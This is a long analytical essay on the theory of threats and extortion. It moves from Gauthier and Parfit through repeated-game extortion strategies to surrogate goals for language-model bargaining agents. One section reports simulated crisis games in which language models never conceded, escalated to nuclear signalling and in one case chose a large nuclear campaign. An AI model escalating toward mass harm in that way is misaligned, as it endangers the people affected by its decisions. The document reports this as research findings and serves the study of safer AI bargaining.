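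On the usual theory, retaliating would be irrational, so a rational leader cannot intend it. On Gauthier's 1984 theory, an intention is rational if forming it gives the best expected result, and an act is rational if it was best to intend it. Suppose that in the demand game a sincere threat works 80% of the time and a bluff never works. The threat is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1 on average, so it is rational to make it. If the target refuses, it is rational on the 1984 theory to punish and take the loss of 3.

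In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier withdrew this defence. He kept the view that it can be rational to do something costly because one intended to, and illustrated it with a puzzle by Gregory Kavka. A rich scholar will pay you a million dollars at midnight if you then sincerely intend to drink a toxin the next morning that would make you ill for a day. You keep the money whether or not you drink. Kavka thought it could not be rational to drink. Gauthier thinks it is, because someone who forms the intention and drinks is still much better off than someone who never formed it.

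A failed threat does not pass this test. Gauthier imagines two farmers who share a lane. One plans to stop helping with its upkeep, since the other needs the lane and will maintain it anyway. The second farmer threatens to let the lane go to ruin. If the threat fails and the second farmer carries it out, neither has a usable lane. For the second farmer, this is worse than maintaining the lane alone, which is what would have happened without the threat. In the demand game, a threatener who punishes ends with −3, but would have had 0 without making the demand.

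Promises and threats also differ in what the person who made them learns when the time comes to act. If my neighbour helps with my harvest because I promised to help with theirs, my promise has worked. If my neighbour ignores my threat, I know issuing it was a mistake, however reasonable it looked at the time. Gauthier thinks carrying out the threat would mean disregarding this knowledge.

His revised test also rules out some useful promises. In one of his examples, you will help me only if I promise unconditionally to help you in return. Without your help, I get 5. If I return your help, I have an 80% chance of ending up with 8 and a 20% chance of ending up with 0, which averages 6.4. But if I am unlucky, keeping the promise would leave me worse off than never having made it, so under the test I should break it. You can foresee this, so you won't help. MacIntosh describes a similar Prisoner's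 Dilemma, in which promising to cooperate makes the other player only 80% likely to cooperate first, and points out that such a promise has the structure of a threat.

### Policies and their limits

Gauthier partly avoids this result by judging whole policies instead of single threats. A firm may lose money by retaliating against one price cut and still be better off than it would be without a policy of retaliating. In the demand game, a threatener that makes ten demands and is refused twice collects 16 and loses 6 by punishing. It ends 10 ahead, so carrying out both punishments is rational by this test.

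Gauthier illustrates a limit of the policy test with what he calls apocalyptic threats. Suppose that punishing a refusal would lower the threatener's payoff by 300 instead of 3, and that targets refuse only one demand in 200. Each demand is worth 0.995 × 2 − 0.005 × 300 = 0.49, so the policy is profitable on average. But over 100 demands the threatener can collect at most 200, which is less than the 300 lost in a single punishment. Punishing a refusal would therefore leave the threatener worse off than having no policy. A rational threatener knows this in advance and so cannot sincerely make the threat.

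Gauthier remarks in passing that the rational response to a would-be threatener may be a policy of threat resistance. We can apply his own test to this policy. The target is disposed to refuse in order to deter threateners, so the disposition has failed when a committed threatener makes a demand anyway. Refusing then lowers the target's payoff by 3 more than conceding, which makes the refusal, judged alone, as irrational as carrying out a failed threat. But it is rational as part of the policy when f = 0.2 and every threatener knows the disposition, because the target expects to lose 100 instead of 200 over 100 threateners. The test would not support a refusal if the loss from it cancelled everything the policy could save.

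Gauthier admits that no theory of this kind can make every act look best from every point in time. An apocalyptic threat may be the only way to prevent a disaster, but on his account a rational person can't make such a threat.

### A useful disposition and an irrational act

Parfit thinks the whole approach confuses having a good disposition with having a good reason to act on it. In his example, you and I are on a desert island and can see each other's dispositions. You become someone who always fulfils threats, and you threaten to set off a bomb unless I act as your slave. My only way to stay free is to become someone who always ignores threats. This is a reasonable gamble, since you can see that threatening me is now useless. Then, in a momentary lapse, you threaten to blow us both up unless I give you a coconut.

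If an act is rational whenever it comes from a disposition that it was reasonable to acquire, I should keep the coconut and die. Gauthier once accepted this conclusion. He later added that I must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made my life go better, and the bomb threat seems to show that it didn't. Parfit then changes the story so that I would have died long ago without the disposition. The disposition has now made my life go better overall, so Gauthier's revised view still implies that I should let you kill us.

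The same problem arises with smaller stakes. Suppose a refuser has saved 100 so far and now faces its last threatener, whose punishment would take 60 from it. It would lose 58 more by refusing than by conceding, and there are no later threateners to influence. But it would still be 42 ahead of where it would have been without the disposition, so under the revised view it should refuse. Past savings seem a poor reason to accept a new loss that achieves nothing.

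Parfit suggests that Gauthier could retreat to claiming that acting on a disposition is rational only while having it makes one's life go better. But trustworthiness benefits people when they are negotiating agreements, and may only hurt them when they have to keep them. Similarly, a disposition to refuse helps while threateners are deciding whom to threaten, but once a committed threatener has made its demand, the disposition can no longer deter it.

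In a repeated game, though, the target may have to answer one threat while later threateners are deciding whether to make their own. Parfit acknowledges a similar overlap with promises, since people may be negotiating a new agreement when they have to keep an old one. Refusing now lowers the target's payoff by 3 more than conceding would, but if later threateners can see the refusal, deterring two of their demands would raise its payoff by 4. A far-sighted direct maximizer would then refuse too. It needs a separate argument for a disposition to refuse only when nobody sees the refusal, the game is nearly over, or threateners respond to the disposition itself rather than to particular acts.

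In Parfit's other main case, which he takes from Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man can take a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer work on him. Parfit agrees that he should take it. While insane, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. On Gauthier's view, these acts are rational because they result from a disposition that is useful to have. Gauthier replied that the crazy acts are useful because they convince the robber. Parfit answers by supposing that the robber saw the man take the drug and already knows what it does. The acts then have only bad effects.

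Parfit points out that the standard theory of self-interest, like Gauthier's theory, tells people to acquire useful dispositions when they can. The disagreement is only about whether acting on those dispositions must be rational, which the standard theory denies. Gauthier originally argued from the standard theory that we should replace it with his own. Parfit reports Shelly Kagan's objection that the two theories are incompatible, so if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's is false, and if the standard theory is false, its recommendation gives his no support.

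Gauthier accepts that his critics' position is consistent, but he objects that it requires a rational person to outwit their own rationality. He thinks an account that avoids this is better. His side of the argument seems weaker to me, since a theory can be true and still be harmful to believe.

A target's payoff depends on whether the target can stay disposed to refuse threats while thinking that refusing would be irrational, not on whether we call the refusal rational. Gauthier doubts that anyone can, because he thinks people can't sincerely intend to do something they believe they will have good reason not to do. Parfit thinks they sometimes can, though they may need drastic methods such as drugs or hypnosis. A designer can avoid this problem in a program by writing in a fixed rule of refusal. But a program that keeps re-evaluating its rules may drop this one when a threat arrives.

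### Changing what the player wants

MacIntosh raises a similar difficulty, which he calls the reversion problem. If a disposition is rational when having it benefits the agent, then going back to ordinary maximizing becomes rational once the other players have seen the original disposition and made their choices. He concludes that Gauthier's theories recommend the same acts as the theory they were meant to replace. In the demand game, a refuser facing a committed threatener would switch to conceding for that round. Threateners who foresaw the switch would not treat the agent as a refuser.

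MacIntosh also finds it strange that an aversion to harm prevents Gauthier's leader from deterring an attack. Someone who cared less about harm could deter the attack and so might prevent more harm.

MacIntosh's solution is for a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma to change its aims. It can come to care more about keeping promises than about its original goals, so that it most wants to cooperate. Many philosophers would call this bad faith, since the player adopts the new aim only to serve the old one. MacIntosh argues that this objection leads to contradictions.

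In the demand game, the target would have to value refusal in itself. If it values each refusal at v, refusing a real threat is worth −5 + v and conceding is worth −2, so it refuses when v is above 3. It then has no reason to revert, because it values refusing more than conceding. This is indirect maximization by choice of objective, and it makes the target the unyielding type that ordinary targets imitate in Kreps and Wilson's model.

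The size of v creates a new problem. A target with v = 4 refuses any threat whose punishment is below 6 and concedes to anything worse, so a threatener who knows this can raise the punishment to 7. With a very large v, the target never concedes, like the man on the island who would rather die than hand over a coconut.

### Dispositions written as programs

In *Artificial Morality* (1992), Danielson moved the discussion from imagined agents to programs. He built "moral robots" that do better than amoral competitors in a tournament of games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. Danielson agrees with Gauthier that constraint can be rational, but puts more weight on empirical tests and on players that communicate, test each other's principles and copy them. The last part of the book covers flexible players, acquiescence and the costs of information.

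According to Philipps, the programs are written in PROLOG and can recognise each other's strategies, so each can predict what the other will do. They meet only once, with no prospect of future gain, and strategies compete on Darwinian principles. This is the case of t = 1 in the calculation above.

One program, Gauthier's conditional cooperator, cooperates with anyone who will cooperate. Danielson thought this wasted an opportunity, because a player can cheat someone who cooperates whatever happens without losing anything. His reciprocal cooperator therefore cooperates only with players whose cooperation depends on its own. Philipps compares the two programs to merchants. The conditional one always sells at a fair price, while the reciprocal one does so only if the customer bargains for it.

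Gauthier called the reciprocal cooperator a moral monster. Danielson replied with an evolutionary argument that conditional cooperators help unconditional cooperators survive, which gives cheats someone to exploit. Reciprocal cooperators drive out both the unconditional cooperators and the cheats, much as a farmer might kill the rabbits in a field to starve the foxes. Philipps objects that the argument is repellent when applied to people, since it would recommend removing the victims to discourage those who prey on them.

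The evolutionary point still applies to threats. A committed threatener gains as long as fewer than 40% of its targets refuse, so targets that always concede help make it worthwhile to threaten everyone else. A refuser bears the whole loss from its refusals but shares the benefit with other targets.

Making one's behaviour depend on another player's rule can also cause a deadlock. When two reciprocal cooperators meet, neither can safely cooperate first, because the other would exploit it. Philipps proposes that two players with the same rule should cooperate by default when their rule doesn't settle the matter, and says that Danielson had already suggested a more restricted version.

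### Why bullying succeeds in Chicken

In Chicken, Philipps sorts players by how they respond to an opponent who swerves and to one who drives on. With Clifton's payoffs, they score as follows:

| Type | What it does | Score against a player who always swerves | Score against a player who never swerves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | Always swerves | 0 | −1 |
| Righteous | Does what the other does | 0 | −10 |
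| Bully | Does the opposite of the other | 1 | −1 |
| Tough | Never swerves | 1 | −10 |

The Bully scores best in both columns because its rule is the best reply to either opponent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same rule means cooperating with defectors, which gives the worst payoff. The righteous player, which resembles Gauthier's conditional cooperator, does well in that game but crashes in Chicken whenever it meets a tough opponent.

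Littman and Stone's program with the same name, by contrast, always drives on in Chicken, so Philipps would class it as tough. In their AT&T Labs-Research slides, they note that it loses to itself because neither copy ever swerves.

When two of Philipps's Bullies meet, each wants to do the opposite of what the other does, and nothing decides which will swerve. One can break the tie by moving to a higher level of reflection and adopting a rule that is tough on ordinary Bullies. If the other follows, they are stuck again. The number of possible rules grows from 4 to 16 to 65,536 over the first three levels, so there is no obvious place to stop.

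A target in the demand game can adopt the Bully's rule by conceding to committed threateners and refusing everyone else. If it identifies committed threateners perfectly and f = 0.2, it loses 40 over 100 threateners, while a target that always refuses loses 100. However, this target rewards commitment, because a responsive threatener that gets nothing from it can gain 2 per demand by becoming committed. If all the responsive threateners do so, the target loses 200. A threatener that commits against a known refuser loses 3 per demand.

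The share f of committed threateners depends partly on how targets respond to threats, so a calculation that treats f as fixed can undervalue refusal. A single target among thousands has almost no effect on f. But when the same two players meet in every round, the target has much more influence over whether the threatener commits, provided the threatener learns the target's disposition first.

Danielson's later encyclopedia article, also called *Artificial Morality*, makes more modest claims than the book. It says that early researchers, himself included, expected ethics to solve problems considered impossible in game theory, such as cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once. Later researchers accept that a repeated game has infinitely many equilibria and study which of them people or programs will reach. The article also reports that in experiments most people carry out irrational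 threats to punish unfairness. This suggests that threateners who punish at a loss are common enough to matter when estimating f.

It also repeats the general criticism that simulations can hide their assumptions in the code. In tournaments like Danielson's, one such assumption is that players can read each other's strategies. In the demand game, if threateners recognise a refuser less than 60% of the time and punish when they are wrong, always refusing does worse than always conceding, even when no threatener is committed.

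## Strategies and objectives that hold out

A threatener that learns from its own payoffs can find out by experience that its demands aren't worth making if the target refuses for long enough, so it doesn't have to recognise in advance that the target will refuse. A target that learns from its own payoffs usually gives in too soon for this to happen. To make the target hold out, a designer can instead give it a fixed strategy or an objective other than its own payoff.

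### Unbending strategies

Press and Dyson's extortioner fixes its formula and lets the other player adapt. Chen and Fu (2022), in *Outlearning Extortioners by Fair-minded Unbending Strategies*, reverse the roles, fixing the target's strategy and letting the extortioner adjust its extortion factor to maximize its payoff. They call a target's strategy unbending if raising the factor always lowers the extortioner's average payoff. Against such a strategy, an extortioner that cares only about its own payoff does best by lowering the factor toward 1, where both players score the same.

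Two extortioners with the same factor can differ in how sharply they react to the last round, and this can change both players' scores. The definition also requires that this difference not affect the scores against an unbending strategy, since the extortioner could otherwise tune its reactions to its own advantage.

The easiest example to follow is a generous strategy. It enforces a straight-line relation between the two scores, as extortion does, but it measures from the payoff for mutual cooperation and takes the larger share of any shortfall itself. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a factor of 2, the relation is

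(3 − target's score) = 2 × (3 − extortioner's score)

In one strategy that enforces this, the target always cooperates if the other player cooperated in the last round. If only the target cooperated, it cooperates again with probability 1/8, and after mutual defection it cooperates with probability 1/4.

An extortioner with factor χ enforces its own line at the same time. The scores must lie on both lines, so the extortioner scores (4χ − 1)/(2χ − 1). For comparison, the table gives the scores when the other player always cooperates.

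| Extortion factor | Extortioner, against constant cooperation | Constant cooperator | Extortioner, against the unbending player | Unbending player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.25 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 2.20 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 | 2.11 | 1.22 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 | 2.05 | 1.11 |

An extortioner gains by demanding more from a player who always cooperates. But an unbending player responds to higher demands by cooperating less, and the resulting mutual defection lowers both scores. Yudkowsky's rule for the ultimatum game works similarly, since a proposer gains nothing by making a low offer.

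### What the extortioner has to be like

The target benefits from an unbending strategy only if the extortioner adapts. Suppose the extortion factor is 3 and will never change. The target then gets 1.40 per round by being unbending and 1.91 by always cooperating, so being unbending loses it 0.51 per round. If the extortioner would instead adapt and accept a fair split, an unbending target eventually gets 3 per round, 1.09 more than by always cooperating. Ignoring the time adaptation takes, the unbending strategy is better on average if more than about 32% of extortioners would adapt.

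An extortioner can take a long time to reach a fair split, because it gains little from lowering its factor when the factor is high. Lowering the factor from 3 to 2 raises the extortioner's score by 0.13, but lowering it from 10 to 9 adds only 0.006, which a learner with noisy payoffs might never notice. Chen and Fu model an extortioner that changes its factor at a speed proportional to what it gains from the change. Under that rule, the extortioner in our example would take about 55 times as long to reach a fair split from a factor of 10 as from a factor of 3.

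Holding out also works only if the extortioner cares about its own payoff rather than about winning. The extortioner stays ahead of the unbending player at every factor above 1, and its lead grows from 0.67 at a factor of 2 to 0.95 at a factor of 10, so it has no reason to become fairer if it mainly aims to finish ahead.

Whether a strategy is unbending can also depend on the game's payoffs. Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, which repeats its last action after a good payoff and switches after a bad one, is unbending only if the two players' combined payoff is lower when one cooperates alone than when both defect. With the usual payoffs, these totals are 5 and 2, so it isn't unbending. Chen and Fu also consider a harsher game with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −3, where the totals are −1 and 0. In this game, an extortioner with a factor of 3 averages −0.52 against Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, which averages −0.17.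 The extortioner still enforces its factor of 3, but because both payoffs are negative, it loses about three times as much as its opponent.

An adapting opponent may have options besides lowering its factor. When Chen and Fu let the opponent learn from a wider set of strategies, some unbending strategies always steered it to cooperation. Others did so only from certain starting points, and otherwise the opponent learned to always defect. A follow-up, *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023), reports that unbending strategies teach such opponents either to cooperate fully or to return cooperation while forgiving some defections.

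In a population, individual extortioners don't have to learn anything, because strategies that earn less become rarer. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) models players on a network. Without unbending players, the population ends up split about evenly between extortioners with a large enough extortion factor and players who always cooperate. As in Danielson's tournaments, the exploiters survive because there are unconditional cooperators to exploit. When unbending players are present, extortioners can't dominate, however large their extortion factor is.

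### Why people refuse to be extorted

People often hold out against extortion even when holding out can't work. In Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, 60 first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each played 60 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against one of four programs, two extortionate and two generous. The payoffs per round were €0.50, €0.30, €0.10 and nothing. Against every program, a student would have earned the most by always cooperating. The students didn't know how many rounds there would be, and the instructions didn't say whether the opponent was a person or a computer.

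| Program | Students | Program's average per round | Student's average per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 16 | €0.192 | €0.128 |
| Mild extortion | 14 | €0.208 | €0.165 |
| Mild generosity | 14 | €0.235 | €0.260 |
| Strong generosity | 16 | €0.237 | €0.280 |

The extortionate programs beat their opponents but earned less than the generous ones. The students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against the extortionate programs and 67.7% against the generous ones. The gap grew during the game. Between the first ten rounds and the last ten, cooperation rose from 53% to 76% with the generous programs but only from 30% to 40% with the extortionate ones, an increase that could have been due to chance. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortionate program never cooperated, compared with one of the 30 students facing a generous program.

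The strong extortioner used a factor of 3, and the payoffs were a tenth of the usual ones. With these settings, a student who always cooperated in a long game would have averaged about €0.19 per round and the program about €0.37. By refusing so often, the students gave up a third of what they could have earned and cut the program's earnings nearly in half. They gained nothing by refusing because the program never changed its strategy.

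Hilbe and colleagues doubt that the students resisted only because they had too little time to learn that full cooperation paid best, since the generous programs were just as complicated and gave similar incentives. In a questionnaire, more than half of the students said that a concern for equality had affected their decisions. They also cooperated 81.1% of the time after the opponent had cooperated and only 22.0% of the time after it hadn't. Someone with this habit will resist an extortioner even without realizing that they are being extorted.

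However, I don't think this rules out slow learning. The generous programs began by cooperating and the extortionate ones by defecting, so a student who returned cooperation would discover the benefits of mutual cooperation much sooner with a generous program. In a later experiment, people played for longer and knew they were facing a computer. They eventually cooperated about as often with extortionate programs as with generous ones, and the extortionate programs earned more. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged a higher score than mutual cooperation would have given them. People who know their opponent is a machine may find its unfairness less insulting, and may also have no hope that refusing will change its behaviour.

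That hope is reasonable when the opponent is a person. Milinski observes that rejecting an unfair offer can't discipline anyone in a one-shot ultimatum game but may in a repeated one. But the extortioner's incentives can prevent this. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, human volunteers played for a bonus that went to whoever finished ahead. The extortioners didn't back down when their partners defected, which forced the partners to give in. This fits the calculation above, in which a greedier extortioner earns less but wins by more.

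Unequal power also promotes extortion. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016) found that people quickly exploited their partners in the way the theory predicts, and gained substantially more than people who didn't extort under the same conditions. In another experiment, people tried to extort each other in several games but succeeded only where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other games, their attempts made cooperation break down.

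### Giving a learner a different objective

A student who turns down money to avoid an unfair result is maximizing something other than earnings. Economists have asked whether such a player can end up earning more. In *What to Maximize If You Must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) prove that in almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's payoffs, some degree of distortion raises the player's real payoff because it changes how the opponents play.

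An example with two competing firms shows why. Each firm chooses how much to produce, production costs nothing, and the price is 12 minus their combined output. If both maximize profit, each produces 4 and earns 16. Now one firm gives its program a different objective, which is profit plus a bonus of d for every unit sold. The program produces more, and the rival's best reply is to produce less. When both have settled down, the first firm produces 4 + 2d/3, the rival produces 4 − d/3, and the first firm's real profit is

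16 + 4d/3 − 2d²/9

| Bonus per unit in the program's objective | Real profit if the rival adapts | Real profit if the rival keeps producing 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.00 | 16.00 |
| 0.3 | 16.38 | 15.98 |
| 3 | 18.00 | 13.75 |
| 6 | 16.00 | 7.00 |

A small bonus costs the firm almost nothing directly, because profit hardly changes near its maximum, while the rival cuts its output in proportion to the bonus. A small enough distortion of the firm's objective therefore gains more from the rival's reaction than it loses directly. A large distortion can cancel the whole gain, as a bonus of 6 does here.

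The rival can do the same. If both firms choose the best bonus given the other's choice, each sets it at 2.4 and earns only 11.52. Both would have been better off if neither had been able to change its program's objective.

Kolumbus and Nisan (2022), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study people who leave a repeated game to no-regret learning programs. They find that users generally have an incentive to misstate their preferences to their own programs. This works even if the other side doesn't see the false preferences, because its program adapts to the behaviour they produce, such as the firm's higher output. Heifetz and colleagues first assume that opponents can observe the distorted objective, then show that distortions can also survive when opponents observe it imperfectly. If the opponent neither observes the objective nor adapts, the firm ends up in the right-hand column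 of the table.

In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy and colleagues (2022) had learning rules compete. A selfish learner changes its strategy only to raise its own payoff, while a fairness-minded learner also considers the players' combined payoff and the gap between them. Selfish learning was unstable in most of the classic two-player games, and selection for long-run payoff favoured rules that took the other player's payoff into account. A fairness-minded learner can steer a selfish one toward outcomes that are good for both, so its success depends on the opponent adapting. Against a fixed extortioner with a factor of 3, the two players' payoffs are equal only when both get 1. A learner that cared only about closing the gap would get 1 instead of the 1.91 it could get by cooperating.

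We can apply the same reasoning to threats. Suppose the designer of a learner in the demand game adds 4 to its reward for every refusal, which is more than the 3 it needs to keep refusing a real threat. Its real losses over 200 rounds depend on the threatener:

| Learner, with a learning rate of 0.1 | Against a threatener who gives up after five punishments | Against a threatener who never gives up |
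|---|---|---|
| Maximizes its own payoff | −415 | −415 |
| Has a bonus of 4 for refusing | −25 | −1,000 |

In the first column, as with the two equally fast learners earlier, the payoff maximizer gives in at the point when the threatener would have given up. The changed objective saves 390 against threateners who would learn to stop and loses 585 against those who would not, so it is worthwhile if more than 60% would learn to stop. The threshold is the same for a disposition to refuse that threateners know about in advance. Here threateners don't need to know about the objective, but they do have to learn from being refused.

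### Surrogate goals

Unbending strategies and a bonus for refusing both make a target concede less, which leads to more punishment when the threatener doesn't adapt. A surrogate goal is meant to prevent the harm from that punishment. It gives the threatener something else to threaten that the target's owner doesn't really value, without changing the target's chance of conceding.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, who has left some business decisions to an AI agent. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Suppose Bob has told his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about the advertisements. She can now threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost and with the same chance of success.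 If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

In the demand game, suppose the target's agent refuses a fifth of all demands and the threatener punishes every refusal. Averages per demand are then:

| | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary threats | 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.0 | −(0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 5) = −2.6 |
| Threats against the surrogate goal | 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.0 | −0.8 × 2 = −1.6 |

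A surrogate goal leaves the threatener's payoff unchanged, so the threatener has no reason to resist it. But the target still loses 2 whenever it concedes, and a learner that refuses only one demand in twenty would save just 0.25 per demand. Surrogate goals help most when refusals are common and punishments are severe, which is also when a disposition to refuse is hardest to justify.

The arrangement works only if three conditions hold. The harmless act must cost the threatener about as much as the harmful one, or the threatener will have a reason to prefer one of them. The threatener must believe that the agent cares about the surrogate goal. The agent must also give in to surrogate threats as often as to ordinary ones. Bob will be tempted to break the third condition, because burning money does not hurt him. But if his agent refuses all such threats, Alice will go back to threatening to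 run advertisements.

Even if all of this holds, Alice is only indifferent between the two threats. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less willing to concede to ordinary threats. In the example above, refusing a quarter of those instead of a fifth would lower the threatener's average payoff from 1.0 to 0.75, so it would do better by threatening the surrogate goal. But a threatener who ignores the surrogate goal, perhaps through incompetence, will then carry out harmful punishments more often. The surrogate goal also doesn't make a committed threatener gentler if it keeps using ordinary threats.

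### Agreements that are safe whatever happens

A surrogate goal is a special case of a safe Pareto improvement, which changes a game so that everyone does at least as well however they would have played the original. Players can accept such a change without agreeing on who would have won. By contrast, two drivers in Chicken who each expect the other to swerve will both reject a coin toss to decide who swerves, even though it would prevent a crash.

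Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, let the players first choose between "dare" and "swerve" in a symbolic game, having committed themselves to real actions and payments that depend on the result. Their example is a version of Chicken in which one player has an additional, unattractive option to concede:

| Choices | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs after the agreement |
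|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff v has become 0.5v + 2.5. Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change a player's preferences, so each player should choose as before, and nobody is worse off. For example, when the first player dares and the second swerves, the second actually concedes, so the first gets 8 and the second gets 0. The first then pays the second 3. If both dare, a lottery decides between a real crash and both swerving.

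In randomly generated games, adding payments like these made safe improvements much more common and larger than earlier methods did. But this approach requires the players to make binding commitments together before the game starts, which a committed threatener might refuse to do. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) builds the agreement into the programs that play the game. If both programs support "renegotiation" and their default choices would lead to a wasteful outcome, they replace that outcome with one that is better for both.

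### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can follow a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4 and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to pay for damaging rumours about the restaurant, and in the surrogate version it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. A third version of each scenario contained a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

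The aim was for a model to give in to the surrogate threat exactly as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary one. The experiment compared four methods:

- a prompt that explains surrogate goals and asks the model to adopt one
- fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the desired responses
- three separate prompts that detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary threat, and respond to the translation
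- the same three steps with a model fine-tuned to translate

Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, with the three-step method close behind. The simple prompt did much worse with every model. The three-step method has the advantage that the model never sees the surrogate threat when it decides whether to give in. If it did, it might refuse more often because the surrogate threat does no real harm.

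A model given the goal of preventing money from being burned could also behave oddly when nobody is threatening it. Oesterheld and colleagues tested for this in 1,216 other scenarios. The three-step method changed the models' choices by roughly 1–5%, and fine-tuning changed them by about 9%. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5% when the model reasoned step by step and by more than 10% when it did not.

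These results show that a model can treat the two threats alike, which is only one of the conditions. The experiment had no real threatener, so it didn't test whether one would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to threatening it. The models were also old, from the time of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3, and GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios gave usable results for it. In less tidy situations, even the equivalent response may be unclear. For example, if Bob's agent could answer the attack advertisements with a positive campaign, it isn't obvious what it should do about burned money.

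### How language models respond to threats

Oesterheld and colleagues had to adjust the models' normal behaviour before running the experiment. In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats. Others often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones, perhaps because people in the training text rarely make threats that don't work. The final prompts included instructions to make responses more varied and to discourage giving in to pointless threats, so the rates of conceding reflect the prompts as well as the models.

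It can also be hard to decide what counts as a threat between language models. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) counts a message as a threat only if the sender signals that it will worsen the other side's position unless the other side changes. A warning that negotiations may fail doesn't count unless the sender is using it as leverage.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of rival nuclear powers in 21 crisis games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both models simultaneously announced an intended action and chose their actual one, which could differ. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

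No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. After 268 nuclear-level actions, which included warnings and displays as well as attacks, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time, and only 18% of the time when the action was at or above the level of using tactical nuclear weapons. The few threats that worked came from players who had already shown they would follow through.

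This looks like a strong disposition to refuse, but it wasn't successful. Threats usually provoked counter-threats, and in 95% of games both sides made nuclear signals. Payne suggests that training may have made the models unable to capitulate, or that they treated any concession as a disaster for their reputation. The set-up may also have contributed. The models played national leaders in a contest that one side would win, several scenarios stressed the danger of looking weak, and there were no fixed payoffs for judging whether conceding would have been better.

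The games also show how calling a bluff can go wrong. In one crisis with a deadline, GPT-5.2 had repeatedly threatened more than it carried out. On the last turn, Gemini cited these empty threats and predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, which a random accident in the simulation then escalated to all-out war. GPT-5.2 won 75% of its games with a deadline and none of those without one. An opponent's past bluffs are poor evidence of what it will do once it has nothing left to lose. The size of the deadline's effect is uncertain because there were few games and only certain scenarios had deadlines.

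Models may be better at noticing gradual changes in a simpler game. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh (2025) entered language models in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament against 240 well-known strategies, and the models did about as well as the best strategies. When an opponent changed its strategy partway through, the models responded within a few rounds. The experiment didn't involve threats, though, and a model that always concedes would see no change in its opponent's behavior when a threat became a bluff.

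## What it costs to find a resistant strategy by training

A designer may want a target that resists threats but not know which fixed strategy to give it, or how large a bonus for refusing. Training could in principle find these, but ordinary training judges each act by the payoff that follows it, which is how a learner comes to give in. The designer needs an outer process that plays each candidate strategy or bonus through a whole game, adds up the payoffs and keeps the one with the highest total.

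### Judging whole dispositions

Powers, Shoham and Vu (2006), in *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems*, give an example in which a learner that compares its actions one round at a time misses the better long-run choice. One player chooses Up or Down, and Down gives it a higher payoff whatever the other player does. But if the other player is also learning, it responds to Down by learning to play Left, and the first player gets 2. If the first player kept choosing Up, the other would learn to play Right, and the first player would get 3.

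The same problem affects how long a trial has to last. Suppose the threatener in the demand game punishes every refusal but gives up for good after five punishments. A target that always refuses loses 25 in total, while one that always concedes loses 2 per round. In a trial of ten rounds, refusing loses 25 and conceding loses 20, so the outer process wrongly keeps the disposition to concede. In a trial of 1,000 rounds, refusing still loses 25, but conceding loses 2,000.

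The total also has to include the punishments the target takes before the threatener gives up. Researchers often let players settle down and score only the end of the game, as Littman and Stone did. Suppose the threatener gives up after 51 punishments and the game lasts 100 rounds. If the outer process scores only the last 40 rounds, refusing seems to lose nothing. Over the whole game, refusing loses 255, while conceding loses only 200.

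The result depends most on the opponents. Against a threatener who punishes every refusal and never changes, refusing loses 5,000 over 1,000 rounds and conceding loses 2,000, so the outer process selects concession, as a payoff learner does. More data doesn't change that choice. If all the opponents are bluffers who never punish, the process selects constant refusal, which does very badly against a threatener who carries out threats. If some threateners give up and others never do, it selects refusal when more than about 60% give up.

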